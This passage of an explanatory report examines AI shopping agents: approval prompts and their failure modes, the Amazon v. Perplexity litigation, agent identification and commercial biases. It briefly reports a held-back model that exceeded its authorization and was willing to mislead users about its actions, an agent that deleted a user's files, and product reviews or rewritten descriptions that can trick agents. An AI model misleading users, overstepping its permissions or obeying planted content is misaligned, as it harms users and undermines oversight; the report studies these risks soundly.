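If a dot's user sets a $200 limit at Walmart, *U* and *S* both include the $112 shoes. But OpenAI doesn't yet let dots buy without approval, so *D* contains no purchases and neither does *F*. The limit would presumably make no difference until OpenAI changes its rules. A user can always make an agent more cautious, but can make it less cautious only as far as the developer and the service permit.

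The rules are easier to enforce when the agent uses an API. Placing an order is a separate operation with its own name, so the agent's software can hold the request until the user approves it. MCP also lets a server label its tools as read-only or destructive, though the labels could be wrong, by mistake or on purpose. In a browser, "Place order" and "Next" are both ordinary clicks, so the software has to infer from the page which one spends money, and it can make mistakes.

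### Whether agents know when to ask

In 2025, OpenAI tested how often ChatGPT agent asked the user before taking an action that required confirmation, a measure called confirmation recall. The agent's overall score was 91.0%, about the same as the 90.8% and 92.1% scored by two versions of Operator. OpenAI says that 91.0% is an underestimate because the test wrongly counted many confirmations as missing.

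The agent did better on the most serious actions. It asked every time before completing a financial transaction or editing permissions, such as those on a shared document, and 99.9% of the time before sending a high-stakes message. These results are encouraging for the shoe errand, because it is easy to recognize that paying needs approval. Robb's case is harder because sending a pickup address to a buyer is a normal part of selling something, and whether it needs another approval depends on who the buyer is and what the seller has already agreed to.

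Recall also doesn't measure unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. To detect this, a test would also have to measure precision, the share of the agent's requests for approval that were needed. If a task includes 10 actions that need approval and the agent asks its user about those 10 and 30 others, its recall is 100% but its precision is 25%.

As a second safeguard, OpenAI made ChatGPT agent pause if the user became inactive or left the conversation while the agent's browser was signed in to something sensitive, such as email or a bank. This gave the user a chance to notice an action the agent should have asked about. But the same safeguard would prevent an agent from working overnight in those accounts while the user is away.

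These results are old, but newer models aren't always better at this. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. A safety executive said it fell slightly short of the company's standard for staying within its assigned task and authorization, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

### Whether users read what they approve

Even if an agent always asks at the right time, the user may approve without thinking. Meta executives told Axios that people may start approving requests reflexively if they have to approve every small action. Anthropic makes the same point about Duet and calls the problem "approval fatigue". It says it will keep adjusting how often Duet asks.

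Few experiments have tested approval fatigue with shopping agents, but researchers have studied similar prompts for years. In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues studied the permission screens that Android phones then showed before installing an app. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during an installation. In an online survey, 3% of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

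People don't ignore every warning. In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Users continued past about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only 33% of Firefox's. In both browsers, they continued past fewer than a quarter of malware and phishing warnings. One possible reason for the difference between browsers is that Firefox could remember a user's decision about a site, whereas Chrome asked again. If so, asking less often may have made people take the warnings more seriously.

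These results may not apply to shopping agents, because someone buying shoes has more reason to check the price than someone eager to play a game has to read its permissions. The fingerprint check in ChatGPT Wallet may also make people pause, but it only proves that the user is present, not that they have read the screen. People may also become less careful as they come to trust an agent. Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent are more likely than new ones to let it work without approving each step.

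Frequent requests also create an opportunity for attackers, because users who are used to answering them may be less likely to check that each one is genuine. Anthropic warns that someone could imitate Duet's password form, and tells users that genuine requests appear only in the Claude app or on claude.ai, during a sign-in the user started.

### What a summary leaves out

A user who does read the request can judge only what it shows. If the card shows just the merchant, items, total and payment method, the user can see that the shoes cost $121 but not that they will arrive on Monday. Tom's Guide suggests telling the dot to include shipping, taxes and any recurring charges before it asks for approval. That makes the price clearer, but the user still wouldn't know about the $95 pair that the agent rejected or the shops it never tried. The user, an "approver" on Feng and colleagues' scale,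 decides only whether to buy the pair the agent chose, which leaves the agent with most of the discretion.

The summary can also be wrong. If the agent has mistaken a women's shoe for a men's, its description may repeat the mistake. The agent might even mislead the user deliberately. According to Business Standard, OpenAI said that the Astra model it held back in September was highly willing to mislead users about its actions. A cart mandate offers some protection because the shop has to sign the items and price, so the user doesn't have to rely only on the agent's account of them.

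So for an approval to stop a mistake, the agent has to ask, the user has to read the request, and the mistake has to be visible in it. If *r*, *c* and *d* are the probabilities of these three things, each given the ones before it, the approval can stop the mistake with a probability of at most

*p* = *r* × *c* × *d*

Suppose an agent makes 100 purchases in a year, and three of them would be mistakes if nobody stepped in. The agent asks before every purchase, the user reads half the requests properly, and half the mistakes are visible. Then *p*, the chance of preventing a given mistake, is 1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. The user answers 100 requests and prevents 0.75 mistakes on average.

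Now suppose the agent asks only about the 20 riskiest purchases, which include two of the three mistakes. Because there are fewer requests, the user reads 90% of them. The user then prevents 2 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.9 mistakes, with a fifth of the effort. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the agent being able to tell which purchases are risky, but the example shows how asking less often could prevent more mistakes.

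### Limits and refunds instead of prompts

Some people might argue that, for everyday purchases, users would be better off with a spending limit and a good returns policy than with approval prompts. A distracted user could approve a $900 mistake, but a limit works even when the user isn't paying attention. If an agent can spend no more than $200 a month, the user can lose no more than that each month, even if the agent misreads something or someone tricks it.

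Returns can reduce the loss further. According to The Paypers, eligible purchases that Muse makes through Link come with free returns and a return guarantee. Walmart's usual returns policy also covers purchases by agents. If the agent orders the wrong shoes, the user may lose only the time it takes to send them back, which might be better than reading 100 approval requests a year.

This argument depends on the details of the limit. A limit of $100 per purchase wouldn't stop an agent from making 30 purchases at $99 each, for a total of $2,970, so the limit has to cover total spending as well. Refunds don't fix every mistake either. ChatGPT Wallet preserves the card's protections for eligible disputes, such as a claim over a defective item, but those protections may not cover shoes that are in perfect condition but the wrong pair. Even a full refund wouldn't help someone who needed the shoes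 for a race on Saturday.

The argument is weakest for actions that the user can't undo. Robb couldn't take back his address once the buyers had it. Axios mentions Summer Yue, a Meta employee who reported that an OpenClaw agent had deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email. A spending limit wouldn't have helped either of them, because neither action cost any money.

This suggests that when deciding whether to ask, an agent should give more weight to how easily the user can undo an action than to whether it involves a payment. Duet partly follows this principle by asking before it deletes information or sends sensitive messages. But it also asks before every payment, whether for a $4 carton of milk or a $900 non-refundable flight. An intent mandate could treat these purchases differently, because the user can require that anything the agent buys be refundable.

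Many users would rather approve each purchase. In a 2026 survey by Okta, a company that makes login systems, only 31% of respondents said they were likely to let an agent complete a purchase without checking it first, and 41% ruled it out. Among early adopters of technology, 62% were willing. Developers therefore have a good reason to ask for approval at first, though the survey didn't measure how carefully people would read their hundredth request. For groceries that users buy every week, a monthly limit and easy refunds would probably protect them better than repeated approval requests. The agent should still ask before booking a flight or messaging a stranger.

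## Whether a website must admit a user's agent

A user may let an agent spend $120 on running shoes at a particular shop, but the shop can still refuse the agent access. It can forbid agents in its terms of use, block them technically or sue their developers.

Terms of use are a website's least expensive way to restrict agents. A shop's terms can ban automated tools or allow only agents that identify themselves, and the shop can close the accounts of customers who break them. According to *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), a client note from the law firm Cooley, websites may also want to send cease-and-desist letters to developers whose agents ignore the terms, because the letters would strengthen a later argument that the access was unauthorized.

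Technical blocks work faster. A site can look for software that identifies itself by an unfamiliar name, visits from data centres, or clicking that is too quick for a person, and then present a CAPTCHA or refuse the request. These methods can mistakenly stop a customer who types fast or miss an agent that behaves like a customer.

Lawsuits are slow and expensive, but a court order can stop an agent that gets past the blocks. The most important case so far is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, about the assistant in the Comet browser.

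### Amazon v. Perplexity

Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that its AI products weren't allowed in the Amazon store. Amazon repeated this after the launch, when Comet's assistant began shopping there. The companies also disagreed about the user-agent string, the text a browser sends with each request to identify itself. Amazon wanted Comet's string to show when the assistant was active, which would have let Amazon block it. Perplexity declined, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026).

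Amazon sued Perplexity in a federal court in California in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and California's equivalent. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. It barred Comet's assistant from customers' password-protected Amazon accounts. Chesney found that Amazon would probably win because it hadn't authorized the access, whether or not its customers had. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports that she refused Perplexity's request to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond in case the injunction turned out to be wrong.

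The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the injunction before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026). At the hearing in June, the judges seemed unsure how to think about the technology. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key that it then used to enter Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to a report on Stockopedia.

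On 4 August 2026, the court vacated the injunction. It was the first federal appeals court to rule on whether agents acting for users can legally use online platforms. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

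The Ninth Circuit removed the injunction and sent the case back to Chesney's court, though some press reports wrongly say it dismissed the case. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint there. The complaint accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted, and it now relied on contract law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

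Perplexity asked the court to dismiss the amended suit. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about Perplexity employees' conduct, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The judge has since dismissed part of the suit but let Amazon pursue its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, published on 1 December). Amazon still has to prove those claims.

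### Why the court decided that the user accesses Amazon

To win under the CFAA, Amazon has to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The Ninth Circuit considered only whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all.

The Ninth Circuit began with the meaning of "access", which the Supreme Court had defined in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) as entering a computer system or a part of one, such as a folder. The CFAA applies to "whoever" does this, and the Ninth Circuit read "whoever" as referring to a person. It called Comet's assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the assistant couldn't be the one that accessed Amazon.

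That left the user and Perplexity, because the legal definition of "whoever" includes companies. The court chose between them by looking at how the information travels. Perplexity's servers send instructions to the assistant, but the user's browser sends every request to Amazon. The assistant also depends on the user to give it a task. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help.

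Two earlier cases about Facebook helped to show when a company is liable for how its software uses another company's site. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held a company liable after its systems caused messages to go out on Facebook. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a lower court sided with the maker of a browser extension that passively collected data Facebook had already sent to the user. Comet's assistant does more than that extension. But like BrandTotal, Perplexity didn't communicate directly with the other company's servers, and Ropes & Gray, a law firm, calls this decisive.

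The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity's access were a crime, its users might be guilty of helping. The court doubted that Congress had meant to expose people to prosecution for shopping with an AI browser.

Amazon's evidence of harm didn't persuade the court either. Amazon argued that the assistant might not choose the best product or price, but the court thought customers would blame the assistant they had chosen. It also found the evidence of security risks limited. California's law defines access more broadly, but the court reached the same result because that law also focuses on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access.

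The weakest step in this reasoning is probably inferring who is acting from whose computer sends the requests. A model on Perplexity's servers chooses every click, and a user who asks for running shoes may never look at the page. Amazon argued that this made the assistant's actions Perplexity's. Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser's autofill, according to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026). That comparison understates what the assistant does, because autofill doesn't choose products.

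But Amazon's argument would also cover too much if it applied to any software that follows its maker's instructions. It would imply that Google enters a shop whenever someone visits the shop's website in Chrome, which hardly anyone would say. The assistant falls somewhere between a browser and a hired shopper, and the CFAA dates from 1986, before web browsers or AI shopping assistants existed.

Courts have faced similar questions before. The law professor Eric Goldman recalls two cases in comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. In the Cablevision case, a company recorded television programmes on its own servers at its customers' request, and the court decided that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. In 2007, Ticketmaster won a case against RMG, which Goldman understands to have supplied ticket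 brokers with buying software and helped them avoid blocks. Goldman expects courts to look closely at how much a developer helps its users, though nobody yet knows how much help is too much.

We can't infer from the decision how autonomous the assistant is. It could search for shoes, compare them and pick a pair without help, and the user would still be the one who accessed Amazon. The user can remain responsible for an action even when the agent has made most of the choices.

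### What the court left open

The judges kept their decision narrow, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They didn't decide whether Perplexity had authorization or whether Amazon had lost $5,000, and they left open claims based on contract or tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence). A footnote says that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms for users.

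A developer could defeat a hacking claim and still have to keep its agent off a site because of a contract claim. An earlier dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that collected data from public profiles, had a similar result. The Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that collecting public data didn't count as access without authorization under the CFAA, but the lower court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. According to Ropes & Gray, the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

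A shop's terms, however, most obviously bind its customers. If Amazon's customers break their agreement by sending an agent, Amazon could in principle sue them, but closing their accounts would be cheaper and attract less bad publicity. To win a case against the agent's developer, the shop would probably have to show that the developer had also accepted the terms or had knowingly led customers to break them.

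Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* notes that the outcome of a case could differ if the developer had more control over its agent, the agent had more autonomy, or the developer's servers communicated directly with the website.

Developers advertise agents that need little direction, but the argument that worked for Perplexity is stronger when the user directs the agent closely. If someone tells an agent to "replace my running shoes whenever they wear out" and it orders a pair eight months later, the user did ask for the purchase, but much less directly than a Comet user who asks for a pair today.

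### Agents that run in the developer's cloud

The Ninth Circuit hasn't ruled on an agent such as Muse or a dot, so its reasoning applies to them only by inference. Both run in their developers' clouds, Muse on a dedicated virtual machine, according to Axios. So when one of them opens a shop's website, the request doesn't pass through the user's computer.

| What the court considered | Comet on the user's computer | Muse or a dot in the cloud |
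|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent is a person | No, it is a tool | Presumably also a tool |
| Whether the user directs it | Yes, the user gives it each task | Yes for tasks the user assigns, less clearly for those it starts itself |
| What contacts the shop | A browser on the user's computer | A browser on the developer's cloud computer |

The last difference probably leaves the developers of cloud agents with less protection than Perplexity had. Cooley also concludes that agents pose a greater legal risk if they don't use the user's computer as a relay. Meta could reply that a virtual machine dedicated to one person is much like a rented computer, so the person who rents it still visits the shop. The Cablevision decision partly supports that reply, because the court attributed the copies to the customers even though Cablevision's equipment made them.

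If the reply fails, the law would treat an agent on the user's own computer differently from one in the cloud, even when both buy the same shoes from the same shop with the same permission from the user. Developers would then have a reason to run agents on users' computers, even though cloud agents are more convenient.

The judge's recent decision to treat the claims about iPhones and iPads separately may be relevant. Apple restricts how other companies' browsers work on those devices, so Comet's assistant may do more of its browsing there through Perplexity's servers. This is a guess about the technology, and the judge may have had other reasons.

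### Amazon's block of Muse

Amazon started blocking Muse on the evening of 20 September 2026, twelve days after Meta launched it. Users who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated Amazon's Conditions of Use. Meta had already declined a request from Amazon to remove Amazon's store from Muse.

Amazon mainly argues that an app that buys things from other businesses should operate openly and respect their decisions whether to take part. It compares Muse to food delivery apps, which deal with restaurants, and to online travel agencies, which deal with airlines. Amazon also told reporters that Meta never said Muse would use the store, that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, and that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. According to Constantin, Amazon also accused Muse of scraping account data and of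 showing people products without regard to their shopping history.

Meta had addressed the complaint about login details in its launch announcement. It said that passwords and payment methods go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports that Meta also points to Muse's requests for confirmation and to Sentinel, which checks whatever Muse sends online.

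The two companies are partly arguing about different things. Amazon objects that Meta stores the login details, and Meta replies that the model can't read them. Both can be true, and Muse can still access the account without seeing the password. Meta's safeguards might reassure a customer about that access, but Amazon can't check most of them, and they don't answer its objection that nobody asked its permission.

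The comparison with delivery apps is only partly convincing. A delivery app lists a restaurant and takes orders from the public, so customers may think the restaurant has agreed to be listed. Muse uses one customer's account to buy things for that customer, which is more like a friend placing the order. But a friend doesn't do this for millions of people, and Meta hopes to earn money from Muse.

Amazon's own tool, Buy for Me, buys things from other companies' websites. According to Digital Trends, Amazon says the tool identifies itself and lets brands opt out. By that standard, Meta didn't need permission before Muse's first visit, but it should have identified Muse and honored Amazon's request to opt out.

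Amazon's refusal may not last. In November, Fortune reported that Amazon and Meta were discussing how to restore Muse's access. Tyagi reports in *Amazon, Meta Reportedly Discuss Restoring Muse Shopping Bot Access* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had said outside agents would need to offer "a fair exchange of value". The talks also cover advertising and search results, so security is evidently not Amazon's only concern.

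### How an agent can identify itself

The user-agent string is the simplest way for an agent to identify itself. An agent's developer could add the agent's name to the string, and a shop could then treat its visits differently from a person's. But any program can send any text in the string, so a fraudster could use Muse's name, and Muse could send the same string as an ordinary browser.

A shop can also check the network address a request comes from. If a developer publishes the addresses of its cloud computers, the shop can recognize visits from them. This doesn't help with Comet on a laptop, because the agent's requests come from the same home address as the customer's own.

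A cryptographic signature is harder to fake. There is an internet standard for signing web requests, and OpenAI used it for ChatGPT agent. The process has three steps:

1. The developer creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key.
2. The agent's software uses the private key to sign each request. The signature can cover the shop's web address and an expiry time, so that nobody can reuse it elsewhere or much later.
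3. The shop uses the public key to check the signature. If the check succeeds, someone with the private key signed the request.

The signature identifies the developer, but it doesn't prove that the user wanted the shoes or that the agent understood the request. For that, the shop would need something like the signed mandates in Google's payments protocol. Signing also suits cloud agents better than agents on users' computers. A developer can guard a private key on its own servers, but if it put the same key in every copy of a browser, a skilled user could extract it. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning seems to protect cloud agents least, even though they can prove their identity most easily.

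Identification benefits both sides. A shop that knows which agent is visiting can let it skip the CAPTCHA, limit how many orders it places, and trace a series of bad purchases to one developer. It can also block a badly behaved agent without blocking the others. In its complaint against Perplexity, quoted by Educated Guesswork, Amazon said it needs agents to identify themselves so it can make sure they don't put its customers at risk.

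But a shop can also use the information to refuse the agent. Suppose a shop detects and blocks 30% of the agents that don't identify themselves. An unidentified agent then gets in 70% of the time, so identifying itself improves its chances only if the shop admits more than 70% of identified agents. A shop that refuses every identified agent gives developers a reason to hide theirs, and then it has to spend more on detection. If detection rose to 90%, identifying itself would improve an agent's chances even at a shop that admitted only 20% of identified agents.

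These numbers are invented, and a developer also has to consider that hiding an agent after a shop has objected looks bad in court and could harm a large company's reputation. Still, developers would find Amazon's position easier to accept if agents that identified themselves were admitted on reasonable terms and not simply blocked.

### The case for the user's choice

Perplexity holds that "user agents are exactly that: agents of the user", according to Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*. Web developers have long used the term "user agent" for browsers, and people expect to choose their own browser. They also use password managers, ad blockers and software that reads pages aloud, usually without asking each website for permission. On this view, an AI assistant is another program that helps a person use a page, and if a shop may refuse it, the shop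 could also refuse the others.

The argument for admitting agents is strongest when the user can't easily use the website themselves. For a blind customer, an agent that finds the shoes and fills in the form might be the only practical way to shop at a site with badly labelled buttons. A ban on all agents would affect that customer much more than someone who only wants to save five minutes.

Letting users choose their agent can also protect competition. If shops admit only the agents they approve, a new developer has to negotiate with each shop before its agent is useful. Meta and OpenAI can do this, but a small company may not get a reply. A small company's agent might also have the fewest commercial ties to the shops.

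Several civil liberties and technology groups supported Perplexity in the appeal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation filed its brief with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and three other organizations. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), written with the Knight First Amendment Institute, focuses on the wider danger that Amazon's reading of the law would discourage journalism and research. Reporters and academics often use automated tools to study websites, for instance to check whether a job site shows different adverts to men and women. If breaching a website's terms of use violated anti-hacking law, the company that runs the site might threaten them with prosecution.

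That is a good reason to keep the CFAA narrow, but it doesn't establish a right to send an agent anywhere. The Ninth Circuit decided that Perplexity probably hadn't broken two laws. It didn't order Amazon to admit Comet, and Amazon can still look for better ways to detect it.

### The services' case

Services can reply that a customer's permission covers only what belongs to the customer. Customers can let an agent read their order history, but they can't waive the shop's rules. Similarly, a high-street shop can usually ask a personal shopper to leave, even one carrying a client's money and shopping list, as long as the shop isn't discriminating unlawfully.

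The service also has its own interest in security. Suppose a malicious product review tricks an agent that is signed in to someone's account. The customer may lose money, but the shop may have to investigate, refund the order and restore the account, even though it didn't choose the agent and can't inspect its safeguards. The Ninth Circuit found that Amazon had offered little evidence of such harm from Comet. That criticism is fair, but agents are so new that a lack of known incidents is weak evidence that the risk is low.

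Liability is also unclear when an agent makes a mistake. If it orders the wrong shoes, the customer may say they never agreed to buy them, the developer may say it only supplied a tool, and the shop may have to pay for the return. An agreement can settle this in advance, as Walmart's gateway rules do for returns. If the agent was uninvited, the shop may not know one was involved until the customer complains.

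Security concerns justify setting conditions for agents better than they justify a complete ban. A shop could require identification, limit the number of orders and ask the customer to confirm expensive purchases. If an agent meets all these conditions and the shop still refuses it, security is probably not the main reason. A small shop might reasonably refuse because it lacks the time and staff to check each agent.

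The dispute matters beyond shopping. SCC Online lists briefs in the appeal from the National Retail Federation, Airlines for America and a trade group for news publishers. The members of all three groups have websites that agents might use.

### Banks and retailers

Banks have more to lose than shops from a mistaken login. They commonly tell customers not to share their passwords, which would rule out many browser agents. They also faced a similar dispute long before AI agents, over budgeting apps such as Mint. With customers' permission, those apps used their bank passwords to sign in as them and copy their transactions. The banks hadn't agreed to this, and in 2015 JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo disrupted some of the access, citing security and the load on their servers.

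A bank must also consider who pays for a bad transfer. American banks generally have to refund electronic transfers that a customer didn't authorize. But if the customer gave another person the means to use the account, that person's transfers usually count as authorized until the customer tells the bank to stop them. It's unclear how this rule applies to an AI agent, especially if courts regard the agent as a tool rather than a person. Developers have also been cautious, and kept both Operator and Duet away from bank transfers.

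European law limits a bank's right to refuse access more than American law does. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, which took effect in 2018, banks have to let licensed companies read a customer's payment account or start a payment if the customer consents. These companies identify themselves to the bank with a digital certificate, and the bank can refuse them only for objective reasons such as suspected fraud. An AI company would need its own licence or a licensed partner. The bank can't refuse a company merely for being a competitor, so the company has much less reason to hide its identity.

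In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule in 2024 that would have required banks to share customers' data with authorized companies. Banks sued immediately, and the agency began reconsidering the rule in 2025.

Shops have no comparable duty, so each shop decides whether to admit an agent. Walmart admits approved agents through its gateway, but Amazon doesn't allow any outside agent to browse or buy from its store, according to TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*. A Muse user can therefore delegate the shoe errand at Walmart but has to do it personally at Amazon. A Comet user on a laptop may be able to delegate it at both, though doing so at Amazon would break the store's rules and could endanger the user's account.

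## How commercial partnerships affect an agent's choices

A shop that gives an agent access also has an interest in what the agent buys. Suppose an agent finds two suitable pairs of running shoes in size 9, both arriving on Thursday. One costs $112 at a shop that pays the agent's developer a commission, and the other costs $95 at a shop that doesn't. If the agent buys the $112 pair, it stays within the user's spending limit and needs no help, and the user may never learn that the cheaper pair existed.

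### How a partner can influence a purchase

A partnership can affect which sellers an agent considers. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) names Target, Sephora, Best Buy and four other retailers that send OpenAI product data, and says that products from Shopify's merchants arrive through Shopify's catalogue. Other companies keep themselves out, such as United Airlines, which said in November 2026 that it would block agents from booking tickets.

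The order of the results also affects what an agent chooses. A shop sets the order of results in its own API, but a developer that combines results from several shops can move its partners up the list.

Partners also supply the information the agent compares. According to TechInformed, merchants usually send ChatGPT a daily file of product titles, descriptions, images, prices and stock, with further updates during the day. Even with these updates, the price ChatGPT shows can lag behind the shop's. A shop could also describe a product's cushioning at length and leave out a $10 charge for returns.

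Finally, the developer may earn money from the sale, and the form of payment affects what it has a reason to recommend.

| How the developer earns money | What it has a reason to favor |
|---|---|
| Subscriptions only | No particular seller |
| A flat fee from partners for each sale | Any partner, and buying now over waiting |
| A percentage of the price from partners | Partners, and their more expensive products |
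| Payment for a prominent position | The highest bidder |

With a 5% commission, the developer would earn $5.60 from the $112 shoes and nothing from the $95 pair. But the developer also wants users to come back, so the agent may still pick the $95 pair.

### Instant Checkout

OpenAI first tried to earn money from purchases with Instant Checkout, which it launched on 29 September 2025. ChatGPT answered shopping questions with products from across the web, some of which had a "Buy" button. Users could then confirm the order, shipping and payment details and complete the purchase without leaving the chat. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) announced that US users could buy from Etsy sellers immediately and that more than a million Shopify merchants would follow. At first, each purchase could include only one item.

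The feature used OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP). ChatGPT sent the merchant's system the order and a payment token that worked only for that merchant and a set amount. The merchant then accepted or declined the order. If it accepted, it took the payment through its usual provider and handled delivery and returns.

Merchants paid OpenAI a "small fee" on each completed purchase. OpenAI said the fee didn't influence which products ChatGPT recommended, and that products with Instant Checkout got no preference. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT considered whether each offered Instant Checkout, along with price, availability, quality and whether the merchant was the primary seller. Kahn (2025) added this distinction to *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT* in an update the next day.

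So joining the program could raise a seller above others offering the same shoe, but it couldn't raise that shoe above different shoes. An innocent reason for favoring a participating seller is that buying in the chat saves the user from filling in a form. The user loses nothing if both shops charge $112. But if the shop without in-chat buying charges $104, the user would want to know how heavily ChatGPT weighed that convenience against the price, which OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement.

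Very few of the million merchants that OpenAI had announced took part. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* cites a report that only a dozen Shopify merchants were live, though Shopify put the number closer to 30.

Sales were also disappointing, and Etsy didn't see a large volume. Walmart's Daniel Danker said products sold inside the chat converted at about a third the rate of products that linked to Walmart's site, according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout* (2026). Danker thought customers worried that buying items one at a time would bring five boxes instead of one.

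OpenAI removed Instant Checkout in early March 2026. On 24 March it explained that the first version hadn't been flexible enough, and that merchants would use their own checkouts while OpenAI concentrated on helping people find products. ACP became mainly a way for merchants to send product data and promotions, although its documentation still described checkout for approved partners.

### Who controls the last step

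Retailers had good reason to want the checkout back, since they use it to apply coupons, award loyalty points, offer collection from a store and suggest other products, such as socks to someone buying running shoes. Marshal Cohen, a retail adviser at the research company Circana, told Modern Retail that a retailer that gives up the checkout risks becoming a supplier of commodities.

The replacements gave retailers more of what they wanted. Walmart's app inside ChatGPT lets customers link their accounts, use loyalty benefits and pay through Walmart. Instacart's app sends customers to check out on Instacart's website, where the company can show current stock and offer substitutes.

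Besides retailers' wish to keep control, Instant Checkout faced weak demand and unreliable product data. Forrester found that buying something was the least common use among regular users of ChatGPT and similar services in the US, UK and Canada. ChatGPT also sometimes showed items that were out of stock. If Instant Checkout had generated large sales, more retailers would probably have accepted the loss of control.

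Still, the episode shows how much an agent's independence can depend on a partner. In March 2026, ChatGPT's users had to complete more of their purchases themselves, even though ChatGPT hadn't become less capable. ChatGPT Wallet avoids some of this dependence because it doesn't need a special checkout. OpenAI initially takes no share of sales made through the wallet, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users*, so a dot that buys the $112 pair doesn't currently earn its developer a commission.

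### Amazon's advertising and its stake in OpenAI

Amazon has more to lose than most retailers if agents replace people on its pages. It earned about $56 billion from advertising in 2024, much of it from merchants who pay when a customer clicks on a sponsored listing. An agent might click on these listings, making merchants pay for clicks that no person made, or skip them, so that Amazon earns nothing from them. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) draws a similar distinction in an economic model, between an AI assistant that changes which products a person compares and an agent that picks a product so the person skips the comparison.

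Amazon therefore has a commercial reason to keep outside agents away, in addition to the security concerns it raised about Comet and Muse. Its own shopping chatbot, Rufus, doesn't pose the same threat. Rufus can compare products and buy one automatically when the price falls to a level the customer has set. According to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*, Amazon credited Rufus with an estimated $10 billion increase in annualized sales.

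Amazon also has a stake in another company's agents through the $50 billion investment in OpenAI that it announced on 27 February 2026. OpenAI removed Instant Checkout five days later, and Forrester speculated that the feature might return as an Amazon buy button. Poor sales are enough to explain the removal, though the timing suggests that the investment may have played a part.

Amazon hasn't opened its store to OpenAI's agents either, despite its investment in OpenAI. It wants customers to use its own assistant, Alexa. As an investor, Amazon gains if OpenAI grows, but it could lose advertising income if dots do its customers' shopping. ChatGPT users might reasonably wonder whether OpenAI will favor Amazon. The investment alone isn't evidence that it does, and OpenAI says partnerships don't influence its product results.

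### Biases without a partnership

Agents can also choose badly when nobody has paid their developer. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and asked three models to pick a product for a typical person. Each page showed eight products, such as staplers or fitness watches, in two rows of four. For each type of product, they generated 500 pages with random positions, prices, ratings and badges to measure how each feature affected the choice.

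All three models chose products in the top row more often, but they differed on the columns. GPT-4.1 chose more often from the first column, and Claude Sonnet 4 from the middle two. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to one of the best positions made Claude about five times as likely to choose it.

Badges mattered too. The study estimated a coefficient *β* for each badge, which changes a product's chance of selection from *p* to

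*p*′ = *pe*^*β* / (1 − *p* + *pe*^*β*)

If an agent had a 10% chance of choosing a product, the shop's "Overall Pick" badge raised that chance to 24.3% for Claude (*β* = 1.06), 19.9% for GPT-4.1 and 42.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" label lowered it to between 7.9% and 8.9%.

When Allouah and colleagues gave the models a plain list of product data, as an API would, instead of a web page, the models still favored certain positions and the "Overall Pick" badge. Telling them to ignore position made little difference. Sellers could exploit other preferences by rewriting their product descriptions. After another AI model rewrote the description of one mousepad, GPT-4.1 chose it 21.8 percentage points more often, though three quarters of such rewrites had no significant effect.

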